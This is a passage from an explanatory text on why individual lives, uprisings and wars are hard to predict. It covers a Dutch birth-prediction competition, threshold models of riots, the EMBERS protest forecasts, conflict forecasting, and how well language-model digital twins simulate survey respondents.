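These numbers come from 2,121 families, half of the sample. Cantrell and colleagues are saving the other half to check the results. They used standard methods, so a researcher who spent months on a single outcome might do better, though the winners of the earlier competition had similar scores. Cantrell and colleagues predicted six years ahead, while social services often predict only weeks or months ahead. That should be easier, but social services usually know less about each person. An agency also has to apply its model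 to later years, when the patterns may have changed, whereas Cantrell and colleagues trained and tested theirs on children of the same age in the same period.

### Predicting births in the Netherlands

A survey of a few thousand families may be too small for complex models. The Netherlands has official registers that record the whole population's families, jobs, taxes, education and homes over decades. Germans Savcisens and colleagues had already used similar Danish registers to train life2vec, a model that treats a life as a sequence of events, much as a language model treats a text as a sequence of words.

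*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a competition that tested such methods. In 2024, 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023. One part of the competition used the registers, with about 4 million people to train on. The other used a long-running survey that asked about health, values, relationships and whether people wanted children, but its training data included only 987 people with known outcomes.

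The organisers scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted births that happened) and recall (the share of actual parents whom the model identified).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The best model for the registers had a precision of 55% and a recall of 64%, which gives an F1 of 0.59. Among 1,000 people, about 150 had a child. The model predicted a child for about 175 people and was correct for 96 of them, so it missed 54 people who had a child and wrongly predicted one for 79 who did not. Its predictions were correct for 87% of people, compared with 85% for a rule that predicts "no child" for everybody. That rule has an F1 of 0 because it identifies none of the people who had a child.

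The best survey model had 91% precision and 66% recall, for an F1 score of 0.76. The table compares the best models with simpler rules and with a simulated ceiling.

| F1 | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a child for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Age, sex, education, partner and existing children | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Only whether and when people said they wanted a child | 0.64 | not available |
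| Best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Simulated ceiling | 0.86–0.94 | 0.88–0.96 |

The demographic baseline in the second row is easy to beat. Sivak and colleagues point out that the best models scored three times as high, but even predicting a child for everyone scored higher than this baseline. It predicted a birth only if the probability was above 50%, which is rare when a model has so little information, while the competitors could choose a lower threshold to raise their F1. The baseline in the third row is much stronger, and only 38% of the survey models beat it.

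The scores of 0.76 and 0.59 are not directly comparable, because F1 depends on how common births are. In the survey data, 22% of people had a child, compared with 15% in the registers. The first row shows that this difference alone can change a score a lot. Many people had also left the survey before it ended, so their outcomes were missing. When Sivak and colleagues looked up missing outcomes in the registers and retrained the best survey model, its F1 was 0.68. When they also removed some of the people who had a child from the test group, to match the 15% in the registers, it was 0.63. The survey test included only 395 people, so that last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.69.

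A fairer comparison used the same people for both models. The register model's squared errors were larger, so its 4 million records did not make up for lacking the survey's answers. The question about wanting children mattered most. When the researchers removed it, two of the survey models became much less accurate, despite still having thousands of other answers.

### How chance limits the prediction of births

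Sivak and colleagues estimated the ceiling by simulating women whose births depended only on age, partnership, wishes for children and chance. They copied the first three from real women in the survey. Every simulated woman who had a partner and wanted a child within three years started trying to conceive immediately and never stopped. The simulation randomly determined how fertile each woman was, when she conceived and whether the pregnancy led to a live birth.

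Even couples with the same monthly chance of conceiving will have different outcomes. To have a child within three years, a couple must conceive in roughly the first 27 months. If their chance is 5% a month, the probability that they do not conceive in that time is 0.95²⁷, or 25%. No model can predict which couples will not conceive if nothing in the data separates them from those who will.

The simulation also included births after contraceptive failure. An estimated 17% of Dutch births are unplanned, but not all of these are random, since some couples use no contraception or use it incorrectly. Sivak and colleagues therefore tried several values for the share of births caused by random failures. At 1% of births, the ceiling was 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. At 17%, it was 0.86 and 0.88.

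These ceilings are estimates rather than strict limits like the Fano bound. They could be too low, because medical tests or genetic data might reveal part of what the simulation treats as chance. Sivak and colleagues think they are more likely to be too high, because real couples hesitate, separate, lose jobs and change their minds, and the simulation includes none of this.

The best models are still well below the ceilings, and more data of the same kind would probably not close the gap. The register model improved very little beyond about 100,000 of its 4 million training examples. Combining the best models did not help either, and the top five register models all missed the same 21% of parents. This suggests that much of the remaining error is what Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible, given what the registers record. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a different kind of model might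 find something in the 4 million records that all the competitors missed.

### Why similar lives turn out differently

Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American survey to find out what it had missed. They chose many children whose grades at age 15, which ranged from 1 to 4, had been much better or worse than the best model predicted, and some whose grades it had predicted well. The main interviewer for each family knew neither the grades nor the prediction.

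Some children's lives changed after the last survey the model could use. Bella had a stable childhood with two employed parents until her father died unexpectedly. Her mother became depressed, and Bella started to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. For Charles, a small change was enough to make the prediction wrong. He attended an online school, and during the term used to measure his grades he studied in the basement, where he often played video games. His average was 1.75, while the model had predicted 3.15. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

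In other cases, the important facts existed early enough to inform the prediction, but nobody had recorded them. Lola's mother was involved in illegal activities while Lola was small, but an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that let her attend a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. Hennessey said in the survey at age 9 that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. The survey did not record that the two fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out. The model treated her answer the same as that of every other child who chose it, and predicted an average of 2.71, when her actual average was 1.25.

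All these differences add to irreducible error. The interviews also showed why learning error is hard to avoid. Even if an expert reduced the survey's 12,942 facts to the best 1,000 and assumed that only single facts and pairs of facts mattered, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 quantities from data on 2,121 children.

The interviews are better at suggesting explanations than at measuring how much each one matters. Most families can find a reason for a bad year when asked, even if the interviewer doesn't know the child's grades. Other children lose a parent and continue to do well, so even a model with data on the death might not have predicted Bella's difficulties. A sample of 40 families, chosen partly because the model had failed, also cannot show how much of the total error comes from events like these.

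Sage, van de Rijt and colleagues (2026) consider unexpected events a likely cause of unpredictability in people's lives. Their paper, *Luck and Predictability in the Life Course*, brings together sociological theories of luck, studies that find lives hard to predict, and thousands of estimates of how random events affect people later. Combining these estimates with data on how often the events happen would show how much of the variation in people's lives the events can explain.

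The variation that a model fails to explain can include luck, but it also includes facts that nobody asked about and mistakes by the model. *Unequal Luck*, a study of educational inequality, treats this variation as an indirect indicator of good and bad luck. The questionnaire had too few possible answers to capture Hennessey's home life, for example, which was not a chance event that happened after the survey. For retweets too, the unexplained share was only an upper limit on luck.

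Low predictability for individuals doesn't mean that social conditions are unimportant. N-IUSSP's *Can we really predict individual-level longevity?* describes a gap of about three years in lifespan between social groups, but a spread of more than 25 years in the age at death within each group. Suppose two equally large groups differ by three years on average, and ages at death have a standard deviation of ten years in both. Knowing a person's group then gives an R² of only 0.02:

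1.5² ÷ (1.5² + 10²) = 0.02

A government could add three years to the average life in the poorer group by closing this gap, although knowing someone's group barely helps predict when they will die.

### Whether better measures and newer models would help

Some researchers think that life outcomes seem unpredictable mainly because the methods are poor. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) suggest that conventional models may predict poorly because they discard the order of events. A model like life2vec can use that order, but it needs data on far more people than most surveys include. Liu and colleagues instead turn each person's survey record into text for a language model, which has already learned a great deal from other text.

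The Dutch competition included both approaches, and neither won. A version of life2vec adapted to the task and a language model trained on written descriptions of people's lives each had an F1 of 0.57 on the registers, slightly below the 0.59 of a method based on decision trees. The competition tested both approaches directly on millions of people, but it took place in 2024, and language models have improved a lot since then. The teams also had less than four months for the register part and could submit only one final set of predictions. Cantrell and colleagues also left out several newer methods, including TabPFN, a model trained in advance on many other tables of data, which might help it predict better from small surveys.

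There is stronger evidence that better measures would improve predictions. In the Dutch survey, predictions based only on what people said about wanting children had an F1 of 0.64, higher than most of the competition's survey models. When Sivak and colleagues added the register model's predictions to the best survey model, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68 on the people for whom this was possible. The competitors did not have health records or genetic data, which might also help, although known genetic effects on fertility are small.

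Births are unusual because most are planned, so one question about people's plans captures a lot. It is harder to know what to ask to predict a child's future. Lundberg and colleagues found no small set of extra questions that would have greatly improved the prediction of school grades. Lola was influenced by a neighbour, while a boy interested in fitness benefited from a landlord who built a gym in the basement. A survey could ask about neighbours and landlords, but each answer would matter to only a few children, and a model would need data on many more families to learn how it relates to children's outcomes.

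Better models and questions also cannot reveal events that happen after data collection ends. Forecasters can miss fewer of these events by predicting less far ahead. A forecast of Bella's grades made after her father's death could have accounted for it, but would have left her school less time to help. Lundberg and colleagues expect prediction to work better over very short periods, or when an earlier measurement of the same outcome is a good guide, as it was for height.

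Researchers can now test how much newer models improve predictions. The Dutch registers are continuously updated, and Sivak and colleagues propose repeating the competition with later groups of residents. If current models scored well above 0.59 on the same kinds of records, that would show that the methods used in 2024 partly limited the earlier scores. If they did not, researchers would have a stronger reason to spend money on asking people better questions.

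## Uprisings, wars and other sudden collective events

Chance differences in what individuals do mostly cancel out in a city's yearly crime total, but not in a riot or a revolution where each person waits to see how many others have joined. One person's decision can then determine what the whole crowd does, so a forecaster who knows almost everything about the crowd can still get the outcome completely wrong.

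### A riot that depends on one person

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied choices between two options, such as whether to join a riot, where the costs and benefits depend on what other people choose. A person's threshold is the number or share of others who must join before that person does. Someone with little to lose may join early, while a cautious person waits until the crowd is large enough that they are unlikely to be arrested.

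In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the window still breaks, but nobody else joins. Granovetter imagined newspapers blaming the large riot on a crowd of radicals and the broken window on a lone troublemaker among solid citizens, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both crowds.

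If r(t) is the share of the crowd that is rioting at step t, and F(x) is the share of people with a threshold of x or less, then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

If 60% of people are rioting now, everyone with a threshold of 60% or less will be rioting at the next step. The riot stops growing when F(r), the share of people with a threshold of r or less, equals r, the share already rioting.

More realistic crowds can be just as sensitive to small changes. Granovetter also considered 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As the standard deviation increases, more people have very low thresholds, and the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2.

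Near that point, even good measurements can produce a bad forecast. Suppose people's thresholds have a true standard deviation of 12, which leads to about four rioters. A forecaster estimates each person's threshold with a random error whose standard deviation is 3. Her estimates will have a standard deviation of √(12² + 3²), or 12.4. She will predict that nearly everyone riots, unless she knows how large her errors are and corrects for them.

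Chance also affects who turns up. Suppose 1% of a city's people have a threshold of 0%, 1% have a threshold of 1%, and so on up to 99%. If crowds of 100 gather at random, the probability that a crowd has nobody with a threshold of 0% is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. In another 14% of cases, the crowd has one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1%. Just over half of the crowds will therefore produce one rioter or none, while others from the same city may produce a large riot.

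### When people do not follow their thresholds exactly

Granovetter's rioters always act at exactly the right moment. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, simulated people who are less consistent. The probability that a person takes part is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(0.2 × (T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage of the crowd already taking part. Someone with a threshold of 10 has a 12% chance of starting alone and a 50% chance of taking part when 10% of the crowd has joined. People can also drop out again.

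This randomness often made crowds easier to predict. Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 crowds of 100 people from the bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. With fixed thresholds, nearly everyone took part in a quarter of the crowds, and the rest failed. With inconsistent people, practically every crowd reached full participation within 25 steps, because some people joined too early and filled the gaps that would have stopped the others. Groups of ten remained hard to predict, because ten people rarely fill every gap by accident.

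The randomness had a different effect on crowds less eager to act. These crowds reliably stayed quiet when thresholds were fixed, because too few people were willing to start, but some erupted when people were inconsistent. Macy and Evtushenko suggest that this may explain surprises such as the Arab Spring. Both their study and Granovetter's are theoretical, however, and do not show how many real crowds are close to a tipping point.

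### Hidden discontent

To use a threshold model, a forecaster would have to know people's thresholds, and people who live under a dictatorship have good reasons to hide them. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, built a model of this problem. In simplified form, a person publicly supports the opposition if

O(S) + H(x) > G(1 − S) + H(1 − x)

Here S is the share of people the person expects to support the opposition, and x is the person's private opinion, from 0 for the government's position to 1 for the opposition's. O and G are the personal benefits of siding with the opposition and the government, respectively, and each increases with support for that camp. H is the satisfaction of being honest. As S rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks. The person's threshold is the value of S at which the two sides are equal.

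Nobody can observe what other people privately think of their government, so a government that most people hate may seem to have overwhelming support. A small event can then persuade a few people to speak out, which encourages others. If the government eases repression, many people will need to see less opposition from others before they speak out themselves. Timur Kuran thinks this helped to start the French Revolution of 1789 and the Iranian Revolution of 1978–79.

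Even people with excellent information failed to foresee the Iranian and Russian revolutions. In September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left Iran, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. In December 1978 his aides were still looking for a country that would accept him when his French visa expired. In early 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like him would not live to see Russia's revolution, and the Tsar fell within weeks.

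In *Now out of Never* (1991), Kuran applied the theory to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe and predicted that revolutions would inevitably continue to surprise the world. But he deliberately studied unexpected revolutions, so his examples do not show how often revolutions are surprising. He acknowledges that other regimes fall after long civil wars or conflicts that everyone can see.

He also explains why revolutions seem predictable afterwards. People exaggerate how early they turned against the old regime, and historians notice the facts that fit what happened. Marxist historians, for example, point to the many strikes in Russia before 1917, but strikes were far rarer in the last decade before the revolution than in the decade before that.

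### Whether private digital records would help

Searches and private messages might reveal opinions that people do not express in public. EMBERS, a system that forecast protests in Latin America, used daily counts of activity on Tor, a network that hides its users' identity and location (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014, *'Beating the news' with EMBERS*). Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016) suggest in *EMBERS at 4 years* that such a system could show a dictatorship what its citizens really want, and so encourage a peaceful transition to democracy.

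Private data would weaken Kuran's argument if they revealed how strongly each person opposes the government, but a person's threshold for joining a protest also depends on how severely the government will punish dissent and how many others the person expects to join. Both can change suddenly. Some communist governments already had secret opinion polls. Czechoslovakia's bulletin of poll results carried a warning not to show it even to friends, yet the events of 1989 surprised the region's leaders. The polls may have been inaccurate because respondents were afraid to be honest, but people who suspect surveillance will also be careful about what they search for and write online.

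*China at the Tipping Point?* (2013) applied threshold models to China and argued that the regime's resilience was approaching its limits. Chinese citizens knew more about one another's opinions than East Germans had, but China's police were also more skilled at repression. Nearly fourteen years later, the Communist Party is still in power. The analysis may still have been right, because a country can stay close to a tipping point for a long time, but such an analysis gives little information about timing.

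### Why most alarms are false

Rare events create a separate problem, even for a forecaster with good data. Suppose an uprising strikes 1% of places in a given month. A warning system is right 90% of the time about places that will have an uprising and 90% of the time about places that will not. For 1,000 places, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprising | 9 | 1 | 10 |
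| No uprising | 99 | 891 | 990 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8%, are true. The system is still useful for precautions that take little effort, because it narrows 1,000 places down to 108 that include nine of the ten uprisings. An embassy might check its evacuation plans after every alarm, but a government that sent troops each time would usually send them to a place with no uprising. For half the alarms to be true, the system would have to correctly classify about 99.1% of the places without an uprising.

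The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common the events are. If uprisings occurred in 20% of places, the same system would issue 180 true alarms and 80 false ones, so 69% of its alarms would be true. A system that forecasts frequent protests can therefore seem much more reliable than one that forecasts rare revolutions, even if both are equally good at distinguishing places where the event will happen from places where it won't.

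### Forecasting protests in Latin America

EMBERS forecast protests and other civil unrest in ten countries, where hundreds of such events happened every month. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded the project, which began issuing forecasts in November 2012. The system sent alerts by email, each with a date, a city, a reason for the protest, the group likely to take part and a probability. MITRE, a separate organisation, compiled a list of actual protests from newspapers and scored the alerts against it. Unlike most election forecasts based on Twitter data, these forecasts were made before the events and judged independently.

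The system combined five models. One searched news reports, blogs, tweets and Facebook pages for announcements of protests. Three others used the number of tweets with certain keywords, the spread of posts, exchange rates and records of political events. The fifth extrapolated from recent patterns of protest.

An alert that matched a protest received up to one point each for its date, place, event type and group of people. The table shows the targets for the third year and what EMBERS achieved.

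| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quality score, out of 4 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| Share of alerts that matched a protest | 80% | 87% |
| Share of protests that matched an alert | 80% | 79% |
| Average lead time | 7 days | 9.76 days |
| Probability score, out of 1 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

The rules made some of these scores easier to achieve than they may seem. Lead time ran until a newspaper reported the protest, so an alert that EMBERS sent after the protest could still count. An alert could match any protest in the same country within seven days of the predicted date, although a stricter version also required the predicted and actual locations to be within 300 kilometres of each other. In the results Ramakrishnan and colleagues published in 2014, every recorded protest in six of the ten countries had a matching alert. For Brazil, EMBERS issued more than twice as many alerts as there were protests.

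The probability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between an alert's probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the alert matched a protest and 0 if it did not. Since 87% of the alerts matched, giving every alert a probability of 87% would have scored

1 − 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.89

This is slightly better than EMBERS's 0.88, so that score does not show that the system gave higher probabilities to the alerts that matched real events. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do report, however, that alerts with higher probabilities matched events more often.

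More informatively, Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared EMBERS with a baseline model that assumed protests would continue at the rate of the previous three months. EMBERS's quality score was about 0.4 points higher than the baseline's under the looser matching rules and 1.0 point higher under the stricter ones. It was nearly 0.5 points higher in months with major uprisings, but about the same as the baseline's in normal months. Using data from many sources therefore improved on the baseline, especially when protests became more frequent than usual.

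### Planned protests and sudden ones

EMBERS owed much of its success to people who announced their plans. Muthiah and colleagues write that the largest and most significant protests are usually planned, and that organisers must publicise the time and place to attract thousands of people. Other protests recur on a schedule, such as the weekly gatherings of mothers whose children disappeared under Argentina's military dictatorship. Forecasting either kind does not require knowing each person's threshold for joining.

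It is harder to predict when a long-standing grievance will bring people into the streets. In June 2013, a small increase in public transport fares started the largest protests in Brazil's recent history. EMBERS missed the beginning but predicted the protests' later growth and spread. About 68% of its alerts in this period came from the model that searched for announcements. Using announcements was a form of peeking, like predicting the final size of a cascade from its first reshares. Such alerts can still help a city prepare for the next march, but the government could not have learned from them that raising fares would cause a crisis.

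Fares often rise without an uprising, and Muthiah and colleagues say that forecasters have to tell which events will act as triggers. Xu and colleagues attribute this kind of difficulty to interactions between people, which can either amplify a disturbance or make it die out. Researchers may therefore learn how such disturbances usually turn out without being able to predict the effect of a particular one.

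Some misses had simpler causes. In March 2015, around a million Brazilians demonstrated against President Dilma Rousseff, and EMBERS failed to predict the sudden rise in protests. Its engineers had recently installed new software for recognising dates in text, but their translation of its Spanish rules into Portuguese did not work well enough. The system also did not recognise that the hashtag #1Dmx referred to a protest in Mexico on 1 December 2014. Better software can prevent such errors, but it may not be able to identify what will trigger the next protest.

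### Wars that continue and wars that begin

Forecasts of war can also seem accurate because wars tend to continue. Suppose 30 of 200 countries are at war this month. Next month, 27 of them are still at war, three are at peace, and war breaks out in two of the other 170. A forecaster who predicts no change will be right about 195 countries, or 97.5%, and will identify 27 of the 29 countries at war. But she will miss both outbreaks, which most people would want to be warned about.

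ViEWS, a conflict-forecasting project led by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, has run two competitions that approached this problem differently. The first asked teams to predict changes in the number of battle deaths, so a team got no credit for knowing that a long war was still going on. The natural baseline was a forecast of zero change.

In the second competition, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024), teams predicted the number of deaths in each country and month and gave the uncertainty of each prediction. They submitted real forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 and test forecasts for 2018 to 2023. Only deaths in conflicts involving a state counted, which excluded violence between gangs, for example.

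Asking for uncertainty matters because a single number cannot describe a small risk of a large war. Suppose a country has a 95% chance of no deaths next month and a 5% chance of 1,000. The average is 50 deaths, which is not one of the possible outcomes. Predicting 50 gives an average error of 95 deaths, while predicting 0 gives an average error of 50. A competition that scored single numbers by their average error would therefore reward a team that gave no warning. Reporting both outcomes with their probabilities gives an aid agency the information it needs.

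*Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024) describes one entry. A Markov model estimates the probability of moving from one state to another, such as from peace to war, so it can treat the start of a war separately from its continuation. To judge any entry, the organisers would also have to score the two cases separately, because a team could otherwise get a good average by accurately forecasting deaths in long wars while missing every new war.

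### When past patterns stop applying

Kurzman and Hasnain (2014), in *When Forecasts Fail*, argue that forecasts may be most likely to fail at the moments of dramatic change that social scientists most want to predict. They studied the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians, using more than 15,000 Reuters news stories from three decades. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each side's actions from the earlier actions of both. In its simplest form, the equation for one side is

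A's next actions = a + b × A's last actions + c × B's last actions + error

A conflict can be forecast with a model that has one equation for each side's behaviour. Kurzman and Hasnain distinguish four kinds of shock that can make these forecasts fail. An effect shock changes the size of a causal effect, so that one side starts to react more strongly to the same provocation. An input shock changes the causes, for instance through an unexpected attack. A duration shock changes how long an effect lasts, so that a reaction that used to fade in days continues for months. An actor shock changes the number of participants, for example when a new armed group appears and the model has no equation for it.

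With more past data, a forecaster could estimate b and c better, but still could not tell that they were about to change. Kurzman and Hasnain suggest that some historic episodes may be unpredictable even in retrospect. Part of their result follows from the meaning of "dramatic change", because a moment seems dramatic when events depart sharply from what came before, which is also when a forecast based on earlier events will be wrong. Their study covers a single conflict, so it does not show how often such shocks occur elsewhere.

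In a 2017 essay in *Science*, the political scientists Lars-Erik Cederman and Nils Weidmann recommended more modest expectations. They doubted that large datasets and machine learning would allow precise predictions of when and where wars will break out, but they saw progress in the field and more promise in forecasts limited to short periods and small areas.

### A forecast of unrest around 2020

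Structural forecasts predict when a society will become unstable without predicting what will trigger the unrest. The best-known example is a 2010 letter in *Nature* by Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models. He predicted that political instability in the United States and western Europe would grow over the following decade and peak around 2020. He pointed to stagnant wages, rising inequality, growing public debt and too many graduates with advanced degrees for the jobs available. He also noted that unrest in the United States had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970.

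Turchin and Andrey Korotayev checked the forecast in 2020 and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased in the United States and several European countries. Huge protests followed the police killing of George Floyd that year, and a crowd attacked the US Capitol in January 2021. Turchin deserves credit for publishing the forecast ten years in advance and naming the region, period and direction of change.

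However, the letter did not specify how to measure unrest or how much of it would count as a success. It also did not predict the pandemic, the killing or the disputed election that contributed to the unrest. A structural forecast does not need to predict such triggers, but when it doesn't, it is hard to tell whether the unrest depended on the long-term causes.

One success is also limited evidence for the theory. Suppose the chance of rising unrest was 90% if the theory is right and 50% if it is wrong. The success then multiplies the odds that the theory is right by only 1.8. A pattern based on three earlier peaks adds little evidence, and the next peak in a 50-year cycle would not come until about 2070. Researchers could test the theory much sooner by publishing forecasts for many countries, including some they expect to remain calm, and by stating in advance how they will measure unrest.

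## Simulating people and forecasting events with language models

Language models learn from large amounts of human writing, including people's opinions and news reports about how events turned out. Researchers use them to predict social behaviour in two ways. One is to ask a model to answer questions as a particular person would, and to use many such answers in place of a survey. The other is to give a model news reports and have it estimate the probability of an event. In late 2026, the best AI systems forecast events about as well as professional human forecasters, but simulated people are still unreliable substitutes for real ones.

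Researchers simulated voters before language models existed. Holme and Tsvetkova describe an early computer program that the political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool and his colleagues wrote to simulate American presidential elections. At the time, programmers had to specify how each kind of voter would behave. A language model does not need such rules, so researchers can ask it almost any question, including ones that have never appeared in a survey.

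### From a profile to a simulated answer

A researcher gives a language model a profile of a real person and tells it to answer new questions as that person. The profile may contain only age, sex, education and political party, or it may also include a long interview or answers to earlier surveys. The researcher repeats the process for a whole sample and adds up the answers to produce a simulated survey, then compares the simulated answers with those the same people gave. A simulation of one particular person is often called a digital twin.

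In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues followed these steps with 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each of them about their lives and opinions. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and repeated it two weeks later. The table shows how often each method matched their first answers to 150 questions. The last column divides that rate by how often participants' own second answers matched their first. The figures come from the study's November 2026 revision, which used Claude Opus 5.5.

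| Prediction based on | Accuracy | Scaled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The first version of the study reported a scaled accuracy of 85% for the interviews. Scaling makes sense because people are inconsistent, and no one should expect a model to match an answer that the person would not repeat. But it also raises the score of the simplest baseline, giving everyone the most common answer, to 75%. It is more informative to ask how much of the distance between this baseline and people's own consistency a simulation covers. For the interviews, this is

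(69.4 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 50%

Interviews and survey answers together covered 67% of the distance, and demographics only 5%.

A model can predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them, so people's own consistency is not a true ceiling on predictability. Suppose a woman says "yes" to a question with a probability of 88.4% each time she hears it. Two of her answers will agree 79.5% of the time, since 0.884² + 0.116² = 0.795. A model that always predicts "yes" will be right 88.4% of the time, which gives a scaled accuracy (accuracy divided by consistency) of 111%.

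Park and colleagues also tried a conventional method based on decision trees, which reached 72.6% using demographics and other survey answers, practically the same as the language model's 72.8%. Unlike the language model, the decision trees first had to be trained on other participants' answers to the question they were predicting. The language model's main advantage is therefore with new questions that nobody has answered yet.

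### Digital twins and new questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested digital twins on new questions in 19 preregistered studies. They built each twin from more than 500 answers that one person had given earlier about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other matters. They then asked the same people the new questions and compared their answers with the twins' on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a certain article or apply for a certain job.

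In the table, accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between a twin's answer and the person's, with the distance expressed as a share of the range of possible answers. The correlation measures how well the twins distinguished between people who answered the same question.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
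| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The model was 75% accurate, but it was nearly as accurate when given no information about the person. The hundreds of extra answers did not make it significantly more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. They did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to an R² of only 0.04, even after the best linear adjustment of the twins' answers.

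Averages over all the twins were also inaccurate, differing from the human averages by about 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is roughly the error of asking only ten people. Running more twins would not help, because the error is mostly bias.

Some studies report much higher correlations because they compare each person's answers with those of a simulated twin across many questions. Suppose nearly everyone strongly agrees that honesty matters and strongly disagrees that taxes should double. A model that gives everyone these two answers will correlate highly with nearly everyone's answers, although it cannot tell any two people apart. In Park's study, simulations based only on demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's scores on five personality traits, but their average error was no smaller than from guessing the average score for everyone.

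Peng and colleagues mostly used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. They also tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the highest correlation with any set-up was 0.23. Models have improved since then, but the revised study by Park and colleagues suggests that a stronger model is not enough. Their participants also played games for real money, such as choosing how much to share with a stranger. When the model was given participants' interview and survey answers, its average error in predicting their choices was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 with demographics alone, and 0.28 for a rule that predicted the average choice for everyone.

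The twins therefore seem to work best when the profile contains information close to the answer. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions and a basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For instance, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Similarly, a child's height at age 9 predicts height at 15. A profile full of opinions helps much less in predicting what people do when money is at stake.

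In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used people's answers up to 2022 from the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, to predict the same people's later answers. The simulated answers came closer to the real distribution of answers, especially on subjects tied to stable characteristics and values. They remained limited as predictions for individuals and did not reproduce how people's answers to different questions were related.

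### How many interviews a twin can replace

A twin can resemble a person without saving a researcher many interviews, and *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) treats behavioural fidelity and statistical substitutability as separate matters. A standard result in statistics shows how far apart they can be. Suppose a researcher interviews n people, has twins of them and of a very large number of others from the same population, and uses the twins' answers to correct the survey's average. If r is the correlation between twins and people, the best correction of this kind makes the survey as precise as one with

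n ÷ (1 − r²)

interviews. At a correlation of 0.20, 1,000 interviews become worth 1,042. At 0.6 they would be worth about 1,560. This method keeps the average unbiased because the researcher measures the twins' bias on the people interviewed. With no interviews at all, the researcher has no way to find the bias, just as nobody could calculate Meng's correlation before an election.

### Predicting the results of experiments

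Simulations have done better at predicting how a message or a change of wording affects the average answer. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate participants in 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. They predicted 476 effects by comparing the model's average answers under different conditions. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when the model's training ended, so the model had not simply memorised the results.

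This is consistent with the weak results for individuals, because individual differences and any constant bias mostly cancel out when researchers compare two groups' averages.

Predictions can correlate highly with real outcomes and still be the wrong size, as Google Flu Trends showed. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments with both their participants and the simulations. When the simulations used the richest profiles, simulated and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, but the simulated effects were typically 4.9 times too large. The sample an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the expected effect, so a researcher who relied on such a simulation would recruit only about one twenty-fourth of the people needed. In one experiment, the participants showed no clear effect, but simulations based on demographics showed a statistically significant one. Simulations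 seem more useful for choosing which of several messages to test than for replacing the test.

### Simulated people who are too similar

Simulated effects are too large partly because simulated people differ too little from one another. Researchers measure an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers, so a smaller standard deviation makes the effect look larger. In the study by Peng and colleagues, the twins' answers varied less than the humans' answers for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

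Simulated people's opinions are also more ideologically consistent than real people's. A real conservative may hold several liberal opinions, but a simulated one holds fewer. Park and colleagues measured these distortions in simulations based on demographic profiles and in simulations based on interviews combined with survey answers. The correlations in the table are absolute values.

| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey | Real people |
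|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in answers, relative to real people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
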